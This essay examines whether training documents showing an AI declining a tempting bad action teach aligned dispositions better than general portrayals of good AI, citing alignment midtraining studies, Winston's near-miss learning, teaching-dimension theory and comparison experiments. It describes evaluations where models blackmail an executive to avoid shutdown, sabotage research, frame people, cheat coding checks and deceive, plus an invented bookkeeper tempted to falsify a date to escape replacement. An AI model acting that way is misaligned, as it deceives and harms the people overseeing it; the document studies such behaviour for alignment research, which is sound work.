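# Why demonstrations of declining an available bad action may teach better than generic virtue

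## What are the two ways of showing an AI good behaviour?

A large language model is a program that produces text by predicting what is likely to come next from the words so far. AI assistants such as Claude and ChatGPT run on these models. Their developers want the assistants to have good dispositions, meaning stable tendencies to act well across situations, including ones that never appeared in training. In 2025 and 2026, several research groups tried to instil such dispositions by adding texts about well-behaved AI systems to the training data.

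One way is to write a *choice-point document*, which describes a bad action the AI could take and shows the AI declining it. The other is to write a *diffuse portrayal*, which shows an AI of good character without giving it a specific bad option. There are reasons to expect choice-point documents to teach more, but the relevant experiments have had mixed results.

### The stages of training

Pretraining comes first and lasts longest. The model processes very large amounts of general text, mostly from the web, and training adjusts its parameters (its internal numbers) so that it better predicts each next piece of text. Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026), in *The Persona Selection Model*, an essay from the AI company Anthropic, point out that this prediction demands a lot. To continue a worked multiplication correctly, a model needs the procedure for multiplying. To continue a story about a man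 whose former colleague wants a reference from him for a job they are both seeking, it needs some representation of what the man wants. A pretrained model can therefore imitate many characters, which Marks and colleagues call personas.

Post-training is the last stage and turns the text predictor into an assistant. Developers fine-tune the model on example conversations, then use reinforcement learning to make high-scoring responses more likely and others less likely.

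Many developers now add a stage called midtraining between these two. The term has no standard definition. *Midtraining Bridges Pretraining and Posttraining Distributions* (2025) uses the term for any phase between pretraining and post-training, usually one that mixes general text with specialised material such as code, mathematics and instructions.

In *Alignment Pretraining*, Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) trained models of 6.9 billion parameters on 500 billion tokens of web text (a token is a word or a piece of one), followed by 50 billion tokens of midtraining. They then fine-tuned the models on 2.15 million conversations, about 4 billion tokens, and finally used 270,000 pairs of responses to teach them which response in each pair to prefer. Some models also received extra documents about AI conduct, which made up only about 1% of their pretraining and midtraining data.

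### Synthetic documents

Very few existing texts show an AI behaving well in a hard situation, so researchers have language models write more of them as training data. These texts are called synthetic documents. Tice and colleagues gave a language model a scenario, the actions the AI did and did not take, and a genre. They collected nearly 15 million synthetic research papers, news articles, lecture transcripts, textbook chapters, science fiction passages and film synopses.

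Writing training material like ordinary published text may help a model learn it. Anthropic has written a constitution for its Claude models, a long statement of how they should think and behave. Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) found in *Teaching Claude Why*, an account of Anthropic's safety training, that models learned the constitution better from documents than from the same material rewritten as chat. They guess that models take in new knowledge most readily from documents because that is where they got most of their knowledge of the world.

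Researchers have tried to teach more than good conduct this way. *Social Priors* (2026) divides the beliefs implanted in earlier work into those about the world, those about the model's own situation (such as how its developers train and grade it), and those about how AI systems behave. The methods vary too. Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026), in *Model Spec Midtraining*, used documents that discuss the rules a developer has written for its model. *Synthetic Persona Pretraining* (2026) attached first-person reflections on values to about 10% of the pretraining documents. *Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining* (2026) reports mixed evidence so far on how well such effects hold up under different kinds of post-training.

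### Why a text about AIs might change an AI

The hope rests on the view, described by Marks and colleagues, that post-training selects and refines one persona, the Assistant, from the many that the model can already imitate. The model also learns early in post-training that the Assistant is an AI, and much of what it has to draw on for AI characters is fiction, in which HAL 9000 and the Terminator are prominent. In one example Marks and colleagues give, researchers started Claude Opus 4's reasoning with an unfinished sentence about a secret goal, and the model filled in the goal of making paperclips, a stock example from writing about AI catastrophe. Post-training seems unlikely to have rewarded that answer.

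Description alone can also change behaviour. Marks and colleagues cite a 2023 experiment by Berglund and colleagues, who trained a model on many paraphrases of the statement that an assistant named Pangolin replies in German. When told to respond as Pangolin, the model replied in German, although no training example had demonstrated this.

If descriptions work like this, text full of treacherous AIs could help to produce a treacherous AI. Researchers call this self-fulfilling misalignment. A *misaligned* AI acts against what its developers and users could reasonably want, and *aligned* means the opposite. Kutasov and colleagues suspect that a model falls back on its pretraining wherever its safety training has left a gap. They tested Claude Sonnet 4 in a scenario that invites an AI to sabotage cancer research, and the model misbehaved more often when the AI in the scenario had a name other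 than Claude. This fits their suspicion only loosely, because the model still misbehaved quite often when the AI was named Claude.

As a remedy, Marks and colleagues recommend supplying better characters through stories of AIs "behaving admirably". They acknowledge that they don't know how complete their account of assistants is. Their recommendation also doesn't specify what an admirable AI should do in these stories.

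### The bookkeeper, twice

Here are two short invented examples. Example A is a choice-point document:

> An AI system keeps the accounts of a boiler repair firm. Its target is to enter at least 490 of the month's 500 invoices within two days of their arrival, and the firm will replace it with another product if it falls short. On the last evening of the month, it has entered 489 on time. One invoice arrived on the 11th, and the system entered it on the 14th. The system can edit arrival dates, and nobody checks them. If it changed the 11th to the 12th, it would meet the target. It notices this and leaves the date alone. "I missed the target by one invoice," it writes to the manager. "I could have changed an arrival date to hide that. I didn't, because you rely on these records and a false date would mislead you. It's your decision whether to replace me."

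Example B is a diffuse portrayal:

> The same AI system works through an ordinary week. A new clerk asks three times how to enter a refund, and the system explains it patiently each time. When it finds that it has put a delivery charge in the wrong column, it tells the manager and corrects the entry. A customer writes angrily about a bill she has already paid. The system checks, sees that she is right, and apologises. It also helps the clerk word a card for a fitter who is retiring.

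Real training data includes examples that closely resemble A. Kutasov and colleagues reproduce a transcript in which an AI is judged on a performance measure it considers unfair. The AI could alter the performance data, but it refuses because that would be falsification, and it resolves to object through proper channels.

A and B differ in at least six ways.

| Feature | Example A | Example B |
|---|---|---|
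| A bad action is open to the AI | Yes: it can edit the date | None that the story brings up |
| The text names the bad action | Yes | No |
| Declining costs the AI something | It may lose its place | No such cost arises |
| The AI gives reasons | Yes: the manager relies on the records | No |
| Stakes | False accounts, replacement of the system | A misplaced charge, a cross customer |
| Share of the text about the AI's conduct | Nearly all | Perhaps two thirds; the rest is weather, vans and cake |

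The contrast in the first row is less sharp than it looks. The system in B could have kept quiet about the misplaced charge, since almost any honest act has a dishonest alternative, but B doesn't mention that option.

If a model trained on thousands of documents like A behaves better than one trained on thousands like B, the cause could be the declining or any other difference listed in the table. The cause is even harder to isolate in real datasets, because they vary several features together. Tice and colleagues told the model writing their documents to explain both why the AI acted as it did and why it would not take the other course, so a rejected option and reasons for rejecting it nearly always appear together. In many of their documents, acting well also has a disadvantage for the AI. In one, an AI that checks code reports a security flaw even though the report will trigger an audit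 of its own work.

Tice and colleagues compared these choice-point documents with diffuse portrayals, including public-domain novels rewritten to contain a kindly AI, such as a *Huckleberry Finn* with a steadfast AI companion. Judging from their totals, the rewritten works averaged roughly 170,000 tokens each and the choice-point documents about 740. Unlike the novels, the choice-point documents also came from the same scenarios as many of the test questions. These differences could explain a gap in results between two such datasets even if showing the AI decline a bad action had no effect.

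The features don't always occur together. Kutasov and colleagues trained models on about 12,000 stories that narrate the AI's thinking as it decides what to do, many of them about situations as ordinary as an awkward conversation with a user. These stories resemble B but include the AI's reasons. Choice-point documents also vary, particularly in how much temptation they show. In one science fiction passage from Tice and colleagues' collection, an escaped AI repeatedly simulates seizing control before it rejects the idea, while the code checker in the other document is barely tempted.

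Three ideas from research on learning are relevant to the pair. A *near miss* is something that isn't an example of a concept but differs from a true example in only one or a few relevant ways, like a version of A in which the system changes the date. *Contrasting cases* are examples that a learner studies together so that their differences show which feature matters, as when someone reads A beside that dishonest version. A *worked example* shows a problem and every step of its solution, much as A presents the missed target, then the easy fix, and then the reason for not using it.

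### How researchers measure a disposition

Researchers infer a model's dispositions from what it does. They put it in many situations where it could act badly and measure its *misalignment rate*, the share of those situations in which it picks or carries out the bad action.

The easiest test to run is a question with two options. Tice and colleagues had Claude Opus 4.5 write 4,174 of them, on subjects such as deception, power-seeking and deliberate underperformance. In one, an AI is designing its successor. It can make the successor faithful to the developers' goals, or make it loyal to the AI's own values while it appears faithful to the people checking it. The bad option is always somewhat tempting, since it would help an AI pursue almost any goal of its own. Each question appears in four wordings, and with the options in both orders because a model may favour whichever comes first. A model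 that guessed would choose the bad option 50% of the time. The model that received no extra documents chose it 45% of the time on the larger of the two sets of questions.

Questions like these suit small models that could not manage a longer task, but they record only which action a model selects on paper. Tice and colleagues acknowledge that this doesn't show what the model would do. A few of the answer labels are also debatable. In one question, the answer labelled misaligned has the AI stay within its assigned responsibilities and therefore not pass on safety-critical information through a channel it wasn't authorised to use. Tice and colleagues list that question among their borderline cases.

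A *honeypot scenario* comes closer to showing how a model acts. It gives the model a goal and an unethical way to reach it, and researchers watch whether the model uses that way. In the best-known scenario, an AI with access to company email learns that it is about to be shut down and that the man responsible is having an affair, which it could use to blackmail him. Kutasov and colleagues averaged the misalignment rate over this scenario and two others, in which the AI can sabotage research or frame someone for a crime. Claude Sonnet 4's average started at 22%.

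Other tests look more like everyday use. OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* (March 2026) used real ChatGPT conversations of a kind that tends to draw out deceptive replies. The model wrote the next turn, and a second model searched the first model's reasoning for deception. The paper also included agent tests, in which a model takes actions to complete a task. Some of these used programming problems with no honest solution, so a model whose program passed the automatic checks must have cheated. OpenAI reports alignment scores, so higher numbers are better, unlike with misalignment rates.

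A rate is hard to interpret without knowing the test that produced it. The 45% and the 22% do not show which model behaves better, because they come from very different models, one choosing between printed options and the other acting inside a story. It also matters how closely the test resembles the training documents. Tice and colleagues wrote documents for the scenarios behind 2,671 of their questions and none for the other 1,503, which they drew from textbook material. A model that improves only on the first group may have learned little more than the right answers to familiar scenarios. Improvement on the second group is better evidence of a disposition, although those questions have the same two-option form and cover many of the same dangers.

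## What can a near miss teach that more good examples cannot?

The idea of a near miss comes from Patrick Winston, whose 1970 MIT thesis, *Learning structural descriptions from examples*, described a program that learned concepts from scenes made of children's blocks. A teacher showed it one scene at a time and said whether the scene was, for instance, an arch. The program turned each scene into a description of its parts and their relations, such as which block supports which, and compared this with its current description of an arch.

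In *Progress Report on Artificial Intelligence*, Minsky and Papert (1971) describe how the program learns what an arch is from four scenes. The first shows an arch made of two upright blocks with a brick lying across them. The program stores a description of it but can't yet distinguish the parts that matter. The teacher then pushes the uprights together and says that this is not an arch. The program finds one difference from its stored description and adds that the uprights must not touch. Next, the teacher shows blocks in which the uprights no longer support the top one and says that this isn't an arch either, so the program adds that they must support it. Finally, the teacher replaces the brick with a wedge and calls the result an arch. The program finds the smallest class it knows that contains both bricks and wedges, "prism", and loosens its description to two upright blocks that do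 not touch and that support a prism.

In the 2010 lecture *Learning: Near Misses, Felicity Conditions*, Winston gave the general rule that examples always make the description broader and near misses always make it narrower. Another arch can only show that some feature doesn't matter. *Mega Recitation 7: Near Misses, Arch Learning*, a teaching session for the same course, gives a simple case in which the program learns about a kind of lamp from examples that all happen to be blue. However many blue lamps it sees, it treats blue as acceptable but not required. If the teacher then rejects an otherwise identical red lamp, the program can make blue a requirement.

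The rejected example has to be close to the concept. If it differs from an arch in five ways, any of the five could be the reason the teacher rejected it, and the program can't determine which one to record. In *A Survey of Induction Algorithms for Machine Learning*, Porter (1983) explains that Winston therefore permitted only rejected examples with a single difference. Accepted examples could differ in any number of ways, because the teacher's approval shows that all the differences are harmless.

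Winston's program relied on built-in knowledge and a careful teacher. It could already recognise relations such as support and contact, and it had to rank them above colour when it compared scenes. Minsky and Papert warn that examples in the wrong order could put it "irreparably off the track". Later work depends less on a careful teacher. *ALIGN*, the program in *Extending Analogical Generalization with Near-Misses*, finds its own near misses by searching its memory for similar cases. It did better than a method without near misses on hand-drawn sketches and on features of strategy-game maps.

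### A spending limit

Suppose the boiler firm from the earlier examples lets its bookkeeping system pay bills without asking the manager, up to a limit that is a whole number of pounds from 1 to 100. No bill exceeds £100, so a limit of £100 has no effect. The manager has marked each past bill "fine" or "should have asked", and a new clerk tries to work out the limit from these bills. The real limit is £60.

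| Marked bills that the clerk sees | Limits still possible |
|---|---|
| £60 fine | 41 (£60 to £100) |
| Any number of fine bills | At least 41 |
| £61 should have asked | 60 (£1 to £60) |
| £60 fine, £95 should have asked | 35 (£60 to £94) |
| 9 random bills, with their marks | About 20 |
| 99 random bills, with their marks | About 2 |
| £60 fine, £61 should have asked | 1 |

The clerk can locate the limit exactly from two neighbouring bills, one on each side of it. Random bills locate it much less precisely. With *n* random bills, the nearest fine bill is on average about 100/(*n* + 1) pounds below the limit and the nearest bad one about as far above it, leaving a gap of roughly 200/(*n* + 1) pounds. If the clerk could choose which amounts to ask about, seven questions would be enough, because each answer can halve the range.

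*An Overview of Machine Teaching* (Zhu, Singla and colleagues, 2018) works through the same problem on a continuous scale from 0 to 1. A learner needs around 1,000 random examples, or about 10 well-chosen questions, to get within 0.001 of the cutoff. A teacher who already knows the cutoff needs two examples, whatever the precision.

Acceptable bills alone can never lower the clerk's highest estimate of the limit. A limit of £100 is as consistent with a million acceptable bills of up to £60 as it is with one. A version of Winston's program from the University of Edinburgh has the same problem. It keeps two descriptions of an arch, a narrow one based on the first example and a broad one that starts out empty, so that anything would count. It then requests arches and near misses until the two descriptions match. If it received only arches, the broad description would stay empty.

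A "should have asked" bill on its own is no better, because the £61 bill is consistent with a limit of £1. Similarly, documents in which an AI only declines would be consistent with an AI that declines almost everything.

Example A shows a good system leaving the invoice date alone and refusing to change it. The rejected change works as a near miss, provided the learner takes the refusal as a sign that the change would be wrong. Example B shows only acceptable acts, and most of them are far from the boundary between acceptable and unacceptable, like a series of bills for £5.

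### How many examples does a teacher need?

Goldman and Kearns (1992), in *On the Complexity of Teaching*, turned this kind of reasoning into a general measure, the *teaching dimension*. Each concept in a class has a shortest list of labelled examples that fits that concept and no other in the class. The teaching dimension is the length of the longest of these lists. With that many examples, a teacher can therefore teach any concept in the class to any learner that considers only concepts consistent with what it has seen. For the spending limit, the teaching dimension is two.

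One of their results concerns rules that require several features at once. Suppose a report to the manager can have or lack ten features. A good report must be accurate, complete and prompt, and the other seven features, such as length and politeness, don't matter. There are 1,024 possible rules, one for each set of features that a rule might require. The teacher first shows a good report that has only the three required features. This example eliminates every rule that requires any of the other seven, which leaves eight possible rules.

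More good reports can't eliminate any of those eight, because every good report is accurate, complete and prompt. The teacher therefore shows three bad reports, each lacking exactly one of these features. The number of remaining rules falls from eight to four, then to two, then to one. In general, a rule that demands *r* features takes *r* + 1 examples to teach, or *r* if it demands every feature.

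Bad reports with several faults teach less. Starting from the same eight rules:

- a report that lacks only accuracy eliminates four;
- a report that lacks accuracy and completeness eliminates two;
- a report that lacks all three eliminates one, the rule that demands nothing.

Goldman and Kearns prove that the lesson cannot be shorter. With fewer than *r* bad examples, a learner could blame each one on a single missing feature. A rule that required only those features would fit everything the learner had seen but would be too lax.

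The good report eliminated 1,016 rules, and the near misses eliminated only seven. But all seven were too permissive, and that kind of error matters most in a lesson about what an AI must not do.

The number of near misses needed also grows with the number of limits. In Goldman and Kearns, teaching a rule that sets an upper and a lower limit on each of *d* quantities takes two good examples and 2*d* bad ones, each just outside a different limit, so ten quantities take 22 examples. If good character involves many separate limits, a large collection of documents about one of them will not specify the others.

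Another of their results suggests that a few well-chosen cases may not be enough to teach character. Suppose one AI behaves well in all of 1,000 situations, while 1,000 rivals each misbehave in a different one. To single out the reliable AI, a teacher has to show all 1,000 situations, because each eliminates only one rival. Singling out any of the rivals takes only one example, its lapse. A few refusals can therefore establish good character only if the learner gives little weight to such specific rivals. An AI that misbehaves whenever it benefits from doing so is a much broader kind of rival, and a single refusal that leaves the AI worse off is evidence against it.

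Which examples teach best also depends on the learner. *The Teaching Dimension of Linear Learners* (2015) points out that the earlier work assumed a learner that keeps every rule consistent with the examples, whereas modern methods choose one rule by optimisation. A support vector machine, a standard method for sorting things into two classes, puts its boundary midway between the nearest examples of each class. Bills of £40 and £81 would teach it the £60 limit as well as £60 and £61 would, so the two examples need to be evenly placed around the boundary but don't need to be close together.

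Zhu and colleagues describe a learner that is harder to teach because it pulls all its estimates towards zero. If the true value is 10, an accurate example might lead it to estimate 5, so the teacher would have to show it 20 to get an estimate of 10. They also report that perceptrons, a simple type of learner, learn faster when examples far from the boundary come before close ones. That would be a reason to show clear cases of good conduct first and hard choices later. Nobody can yet describe this exactly how a language model extracts a disposition from documents, so researchers can use the theory to choose what to test, but not to decide which documents to write.

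### Good examples without end

The clerk's problem gets worse if bills can be any size. E. Mark Gold's paper *Language Identification in the Limit* (1967) studied a similar problem, with languages in place of spending limits. In the set-up, as lecture notes from the University of Cambridge describe it, someone picks a target language from a known class, and the learner receives an endless series of sentences from that language. It never sees a string of words marked as not belonging to the language. The learner guesses the language after each sentence, and succeeds if its guesses eventually settle on the right one.

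Gold showed that for some classes no learner can always succeed. Suppose the spending limit could be any whole number of pounds, or there could be no limit, and the clerk sees only acceptable bills. A cautious clerk always guesses the largest amount seen so far. This works if there is a limit, but if there is none, the clerk keeps raising the guess forever. A bolder clerk will at some point conclude that there is no limit. By then the clerk has seen only finitely many bills, and the manager might have a limit equal to the largest of them, in which case more acceptable bills would never correct the mistake.

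One bad example removes the obstacle. The Wikipedia article on language identification in the limit describes a learner that guesses the largest possibility until it sees its first negative example, then switches to the possibility that example identifies. Similarly, the clerk would assume there is no limit until the manager objects to a bill for £61.

The same reasoning applies to the set of things an AI is willing to do. Stories about its kindness give examples from that set, but they are all consistent with an AI that would also falsify records.

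Johnson (2004) notes that views differ on what Gold's theorem shows about real learners. The paper discusses the theorem's use in the argument that children must have innate knowledge of language, since they seem to learn it without being corrected. The theorem requires success on every sequence of examples, including those an opponent designs to mislead the learner. It also doesn't apply to every class of languages. Dana Angluin showed in 1980 which classes a learner can identify from good examples alone. Roughly, each language must have a finite set of telltale sentences that no smaller language in the class fully contains. The limits from £1 to £100 meet this condition, so the cautious clerk would eventually identify the correct one, although a limit of £100 would remain logically possible throughout.

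### Documents as evidence of character

So far, each example has either contradicted a rule or been consistent with it. But character is a matter of degree, so it makes more sense to ask how strongly a document supports one view of an AI over another. The standard measure is the *likelihood ratio*, which is the probability of the evidence if one hypothesis is true divided by its probability if the other is true. Multiplying the old odds between the two hypotheses by this ratio gives the new odds.

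In example B, the system helps the clerk word a retirement card. An AI that is always good would do that, and so would an AI that is good only when it requires no sacrifice. If each would help 98% of the time, the likelihood ratio is 0.98/0.98 = 1, so the example doesn't change the odds between the two kinds of AI. A thousand such documents wouldn't change them either.

Now suppose the AI risks being replaced if it refuses to change the invoice date. Suppose also that the AI that is always good would refuse 95% of the time, since it might occasionally misjudge the situation, and the other would refuse 20% of the time, perhaps because it didn't notice the opportunity. Each refusal then multiplies the odds that the AI is always good by 0.95/0.2, or 4.75, and three independent refusals multiply them by 4.75³, or about 107. After those three refusals, a reader who began with even odds would be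 about 99% sure that the AI is always good, and one who began at ten to one against would be about 91% sure.

This is the best argument for choice-point documents, but it depends on invented probabilities. If the less scrupulous AI would refuse 80% of the time, because the temptation was weak or it feared discovery, the ratio falls to about 1.2. The argument also assumes that the refusals are independent. Three stories written from one template, with only the names changed, may provide little more evidence than one.

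The reader must also take the documents as a fair record. If a developer publishes only the refusals, a reader who knows this would expect to see refusals whichever kind of AI it was, and the ratio drops back to 1. Winston made a related point in the 2010 lecture when he said that a student has to presume the teacher isn't lying. Synthetic documents are openly invented, so they aren't a record of anything, and the argument needs something like the view of Marks and colleagues that training picks out one character from the many a model can imitate. The documents then count as evidence about which character that is. Training doesn't explicitly multiply odds, though, and whether it leads to the same result as that calculation is an empirical question.

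The comparison also leaves out other hypotheses. Diffuse portrayals are good evidence against an AI that is rude, careless or hostile, because such an AI would behave differently in an ordinary week. In most real portrayals, the AI also has at least a little to lose by behaving well. When the system in example B admits that it put a delivery charge in the wrong column, it risks a little embarrassment. If the always-good AI would admit this 95% of the time and the other 80%, about nine such admissions would provide as much evidence as one refusal in which the AI has more to lose. A large body of gentle stories could therefore teach the same thing more slowly, as long as the AI has something to lose by being good in at least some of them.

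### What good examples can still do

Good examples can also count against a rule that is too permissive. Suppose the clerk knows that someone drew the fine bills at random from all the amounts the system may pay without asking. If the limit is £60, each amount up to £60 has a 1 in 60 chance of turning up on each draw. If the limit is £100, each has a 1 in 100 chance. Ten fine bills, none above £60, are therefore (100/60)¹⁰, or about 165, times as likely under the lower limit. Among the rules that fit all the examples, the narrower ones gain support with each new example, which researchers who model human concept learning call the *size principle*.

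The principle works best against rules that are much too broad. Five acceptable bills favour a limit of £60 over one of £100 by a factor of about 13. Ten favour £60 over £61 by a factor of only about 1.2, and it would take about 155 to reach 13. A single near miss at £61 rules out the £61 limit.

Language models may benefit from something like the size principle, since learning to predict text includes learning what tends not to appear in it. But an absence is informative only if the missing thing had a chance to appear. The lack of bills above £60 is informative because the system would have paid some if it could. We learn very little from the lack of fraud in a story about retirement cards, where even a dishonest system would have had no reason to commit it. Good examples narrow the possibilities when they include real opportunities to do wrong, whether or not the text names those opportunities.

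Good examples can teach more when a helpful teacher chooses them than when they are chosen at random. If the limit were £100, a teacher who could show the clerk only one acceptable bill would show the £100 one. When the teacher shows £60 instead, the clerk can infer that the limit is £60. A single good example is enough, but only because the clerk knows how the teacher chose it. *Intuitiveness in Active Teaching* (2020) notes that one variant of the teaching dimension, the *recursive* teaching dimension, relies on learners who know that someone is teaching them. In Zhu and colleagues' framework, the teacher and learner also share an order of preference among the possible rules, which for the clerk would mean choosing the lowest limit that fits the example.

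Goldman and Kearns excluded codes agreed between teacher and learner, which would have made teaching trivial. Zhu and colleagues add that most work on machine teaching assumes a learner, such as a deep neural network, that treats its data as an ordinary random sample. A language model may not treat synthetic documents as examples that a teacher chose to make a point. If it did, the most useful good examples would be those at the edge of what is acceptable, such as an AI that uses all the authority it has without exceeding it.

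Refusals have a weakness too, because a bare refusal doesn't show why the AI refused. If example A gave no reasons, the system might have left the date alone because it cares about the manager's trust, follows a rule against editing dates, or fears discovery. All three motives predict the same act, so the likelihood ratio between any two is close to 1, and more refusals of the same kind won't help tell them apart.

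A different case could distinguish care for the manager's trust from obedience to a rule against editing dates. Suppose the system finds that someone has mistyped an arrival date, and that correcting it would make the firm's figures worse. A system that cares about the manager's trust would have reason to correct the date, while one that follows the rule would leave it alone. To rule out fear of discovery, a writer would need another case, in which the system is certain that nobody could ever find out. Each alternative motive needs its own near miss. A sentence in which the system gives its reason might replace several of these cases, provided the learner takes the reason at face value.

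## Do people learn better by comparing contrasting cases?

Winston's program compared every new scene with its stored description, part by part, but people often study examples without comparing them. When they do compare, they usually learn more, though the benefit is moderate. Most of the evidence comes from comparing two correct examples, and only a few experiments show what a near miss adds.

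### How people line up two cases

Psychologists explain the benefit through *structural alignment*, an idea that Dedre Gentner and Arthur Markman developed in the 1990s. Someone comparing two things matches the parts that have the same role in each. An atom and the solar system look nothing alike, but the nucleus corresponds to the sun and the electrons to the planets. Matching the parts makes the shared pattern easier to see. It also brings out the differences connected to that pattern, which psychologists call *alignable differences*.

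A reader might compare the bookkeeping system from example A with a dishonest version that changes the invoice date. The firm, the target and the late invoice correspond, so the reader is likely to notice the date. A reader who compares example A with the story of HAL 9000 will find dozens of differences, few of them between corresponding parts. People are more likely to notice a difference when the two cases are otherwise alike, so structural alignment gives another reason to use near misses.

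### The wobbly skyscrapers

At the Chicago Children's Museum, families build model skyscrapers from girders and beams, and the taller ones tend to tilt or collapse. A diagonal brace would prevent this, because a triangle keeps its shape while a rectangle can lean over. Young children seldom think to add one and mostly use horizontal and vertical pieces. In *Rapid Learning in a Children's Museum via Analogical Comparison*, Gentner, Levine and colleagues (2015) tested whether a comparison lasting two or three minutes could teach children to use diagonal braces.

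The researchers assigned children aged six to eight at random to three groups and analysed the results of 110. Children in two of the groups examined a pair of models, each about two feet tall. One model had diagonal pieces inside its frame, and the other had horizontal pieces. For one group, the two models were otherwise the same. For the other, they also had different widths, and one had beams sticking out. Each child guessed which model was stronger and wiggled both to find out. The experimenter then confirmed that the steady one was strong and stable, without mentioning diagonals. The third group had no training.

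Every child then built a skyscraper with their family. Afterwards, working alone, each child tried to steady a wobbly one-storey frame with a single beam. After allowing for age and sex, the odds of placing the beam diagonally were about 2.7 times higher for children who had compared the near-identical models than for those who had compared the dissimilar models, and about 4.4 times higher than for untrained children. The dissimilar pair gave no detectable advantage over no training. Northwestern University's *Wobbly No More* (2015) reports that, among eight-year-olds, over 80% of those who saw the near-identical pair succeeded, against 60% of those who saw the dissimilar pair. The untrained children performed at chance, which was 50% because two of the four ways to place the beam were diagonal.

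The results were different in the family building session. Among the 91 children on video, 8 of the 30 who had seen the similar pair placed a brace without help, as did 12 of the 31 who had seen the dissimilar pair and 2 of the 30 with no training. Both comparisons helped, and the similar pair helped no more than the dissimilar one. Gentner and colleagues consider the repair a purer test, because no parent was there to help. In the dissimilar group, 10 of the 12 successful builders had heard a parent use a word for diagonals before placing the brace, compared with 2 of the 8 in the similar group. These numbers are small, but they suggest that naming the difference may help when two cases are hard to line up.

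The similar pair might have worked only because it offered fewer differences to choose from. Gentner and colleagues can't rule this out, although they cite work with adults that points to alignment. Either explanation is a reason to write near-miss examples. A more serious gap is that no group compared two braced buildings. The repair results suggest that a close wrong case teaches more than a distant one, but they don't show whether a wrong case teaches more than a second right one.

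Mary Gick and K. Paterson examined the value of near misses in *Do contrasting examples facilitate schema acquisition and analogical transfer?* (1992). *Practicing Versus Inventing With Contrasting Cases* (Schwartz, Chase and colleagues, 2011) cites it as showing that including near misses helps people form a general idea of what the examples have in common and apply it to new problems. This result most directly supports the argument for choice-point documents.

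*A Time for Telling* (Schwartz and Bransford, 1998) also describes an older experiment, credited to Dibble, in which adults had to learn names for the letters of an unfamiliar alphabet. Beforehand, some spent 10 minutes contrasting each letter with every other letter, some spent 12 minutes copying the letters one after another, and some did nothing. Those who had contrasted the letters learned the names significantly faster than the rest. Copying gave no advantage over doing nothing, even though it gave people extra exposure to correct examples.

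### Contrasting cases before an explanation

Schwartz and Bransford's experiments tested whether analysing contrasting cases prepares students to understand a lecture. The cases were simplified results from classic memory experiments. In one, people who read about a patient's visit to the doctor later forgot nearly all the unusual events but remembered that the patient had forgotten his wallet. A student who analyses the data may notice this exception without being able to explain it. The lecture then supplies the principle that people remember obstacles to a goal.

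In the first experiment, 21 undergraduates each analysed the raw data for one set of four principles and drew graphs of the patterns they found. For another set of four, they read descriptions and graphs of the same kind of results. They then heard a lecture on both sets. A week later, they predicted the results of a new experiment, in which people would try to recall a vague passage about washing clothes, with or without its title. They mostly used the principles whose data they had analysed themselves. On a true-or-false test, however, they averaged 93% and did about equally well on both sets, so an ordinary exam would not have shown the difference.

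The third experiment separated the effect of the cases from that of the lecture. Schwartz and Bransford divided 36 students into three groups and gave them all the same amount of time.

| What the students did | Share of possible predictions they made |
|---|---|
| Analysed the cases, then heard the lecture | 43.8% |
| Analysed the cases twice, with no lecture | 16.7% |
| Summarised a textbook chapter, then heard the lecture | 14.6% |

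The group that did both scored higher than the other two groups put together. But the comparison changed several things at once, since the students who summarised a chapter had different materials as well as a different task. John Sweller, an educational psychologist, made this objection to the research. Schwartz and colleagues accepted it, so they gave every student the same contrasting cases in their 2011 experiments.

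The students were 13- and 14-year-olds learning about density. One worksheet showed three companies that transport clowns by bus. Each company had two buses of different sizes but packed both equally tightly. Two of the six buses held the same number of clowns in different amounts of space, to draw attention to bus size. Half the students learned the formula for density first and then applied it to each company. The others had to invent a "crowdedness index" that would work for all three, and heard the standard explanation only after four such lessons.

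In the first experiment, 128 students redrew the worksheet from memory a day after the clown lesson. The inventors reproduced 76% of its matching ratios, compared with 52% for the students who had learned the formula first. Both groups remembered about the same number of incidental details. Three weeks after the teaching ended, a biology test included a question about the stiffness of four trampolines, which also depends on a ratio. The inventors used a ratio for 54% of the trampolines and the other students for 23%. The groups again showed no reliable difference on ordinary word problems.

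A second experiment with 120 students gave similar results, and videos of 24 pairs at work suggest why. The inventors switched their attention from one company to another 20 times on average, compared with 6 times for the students with the formula. Students who had the formula could deal with each company separately, so they had little reason to compare them.

Both groups in these experiments had the contrasting cases, so the results don't measure the value of contrast, though they are often cited in its favour. They show that learners can fail to benefit from contrasts when they have no reason to use them. To measure the value of the contrasts, researchers would also need a worksheet on which all the companies packed their buses to the same density. Schwartz and colleagues suggest this experiment and predict that students would learn less from such a sheet, but they did not run it. The students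 were also looking for what three valid examples had in common, which is closer to reading three stories about honest AIs than to reading one about an honest AI and one about a dishonest AI.

### How large is the effect?

In *Learning Through Case Comparisons*, Alfieri, Nokes-Malach and Schunn (2013) combined 57 experiments containing 336 tests. They measured effects with Cohen's *d*, the difference between two groups' average scores divided by the standard deviation, a measure of how widely individual scores vary. Across all the tests, *d* was 0.50 in favour of comparing cases (95% confidence interval 0.44 to 0.56), which means the average student who compared cases would outscore about 69% of the students who did something else. When they gave each experiment a single average, *d* was 0.60.

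The effect varied a good deal with the circumstances:

| Circumstance | Effect size (*d*) |
|---|---|
| Learners looked for similarities | 0.68 |
| Learners looked for similarities and differences | 0.28 |
| Learners looked only for differences | −0.19 |
| Teacher stated the principle after the comparison | 1.18 |
| Teacher did not state the principle | 0.47 |
| Teacher stated the principle before the comparison | 0.37 |
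| Test came immediately | 0.57 |
| Test came on a later day | 0.22 |
| Other group studied the same cases one after another | 0.37 |
| Other group studied only one case | 0.92 |

The 0.37 in the second-last row is the fairest estimate of the effect of comparison itself, because both groups saw the same material. The 0.92 also includes the benefit of seeing a second case. Children and adults gained about equally, as did novices and more experienced learners, and comparison worked as well in classrooms as in laboratories.

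Publication bias may have inflated the average. The six experiments from conference proceedings averaged 0.28, compared with 0.59 in the leading journals and 0.73 in other journals. Alfieri and colleagues calculate that it would take 2,795 unpublished experiments to make the overall effect statistically insignificant, so publication bias is unlikely to explain the whole effect, but the true average could be smaller. In four of the experiments, the students who compared cases did slightly worse than the others.

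Near misses are meant to show a difference, and the first three rows are weaker evidence against them than they seem. The negative figure comes from seven tests in a single algebra experiment, in which students compared two correct methods of solving an equation to see which was easier to use. Most of the other studies taught one idea through two examples of it, and their tests seldom required students to tell that idea from another. Looking for similarities is the better strategy for learning a single idea in this way.

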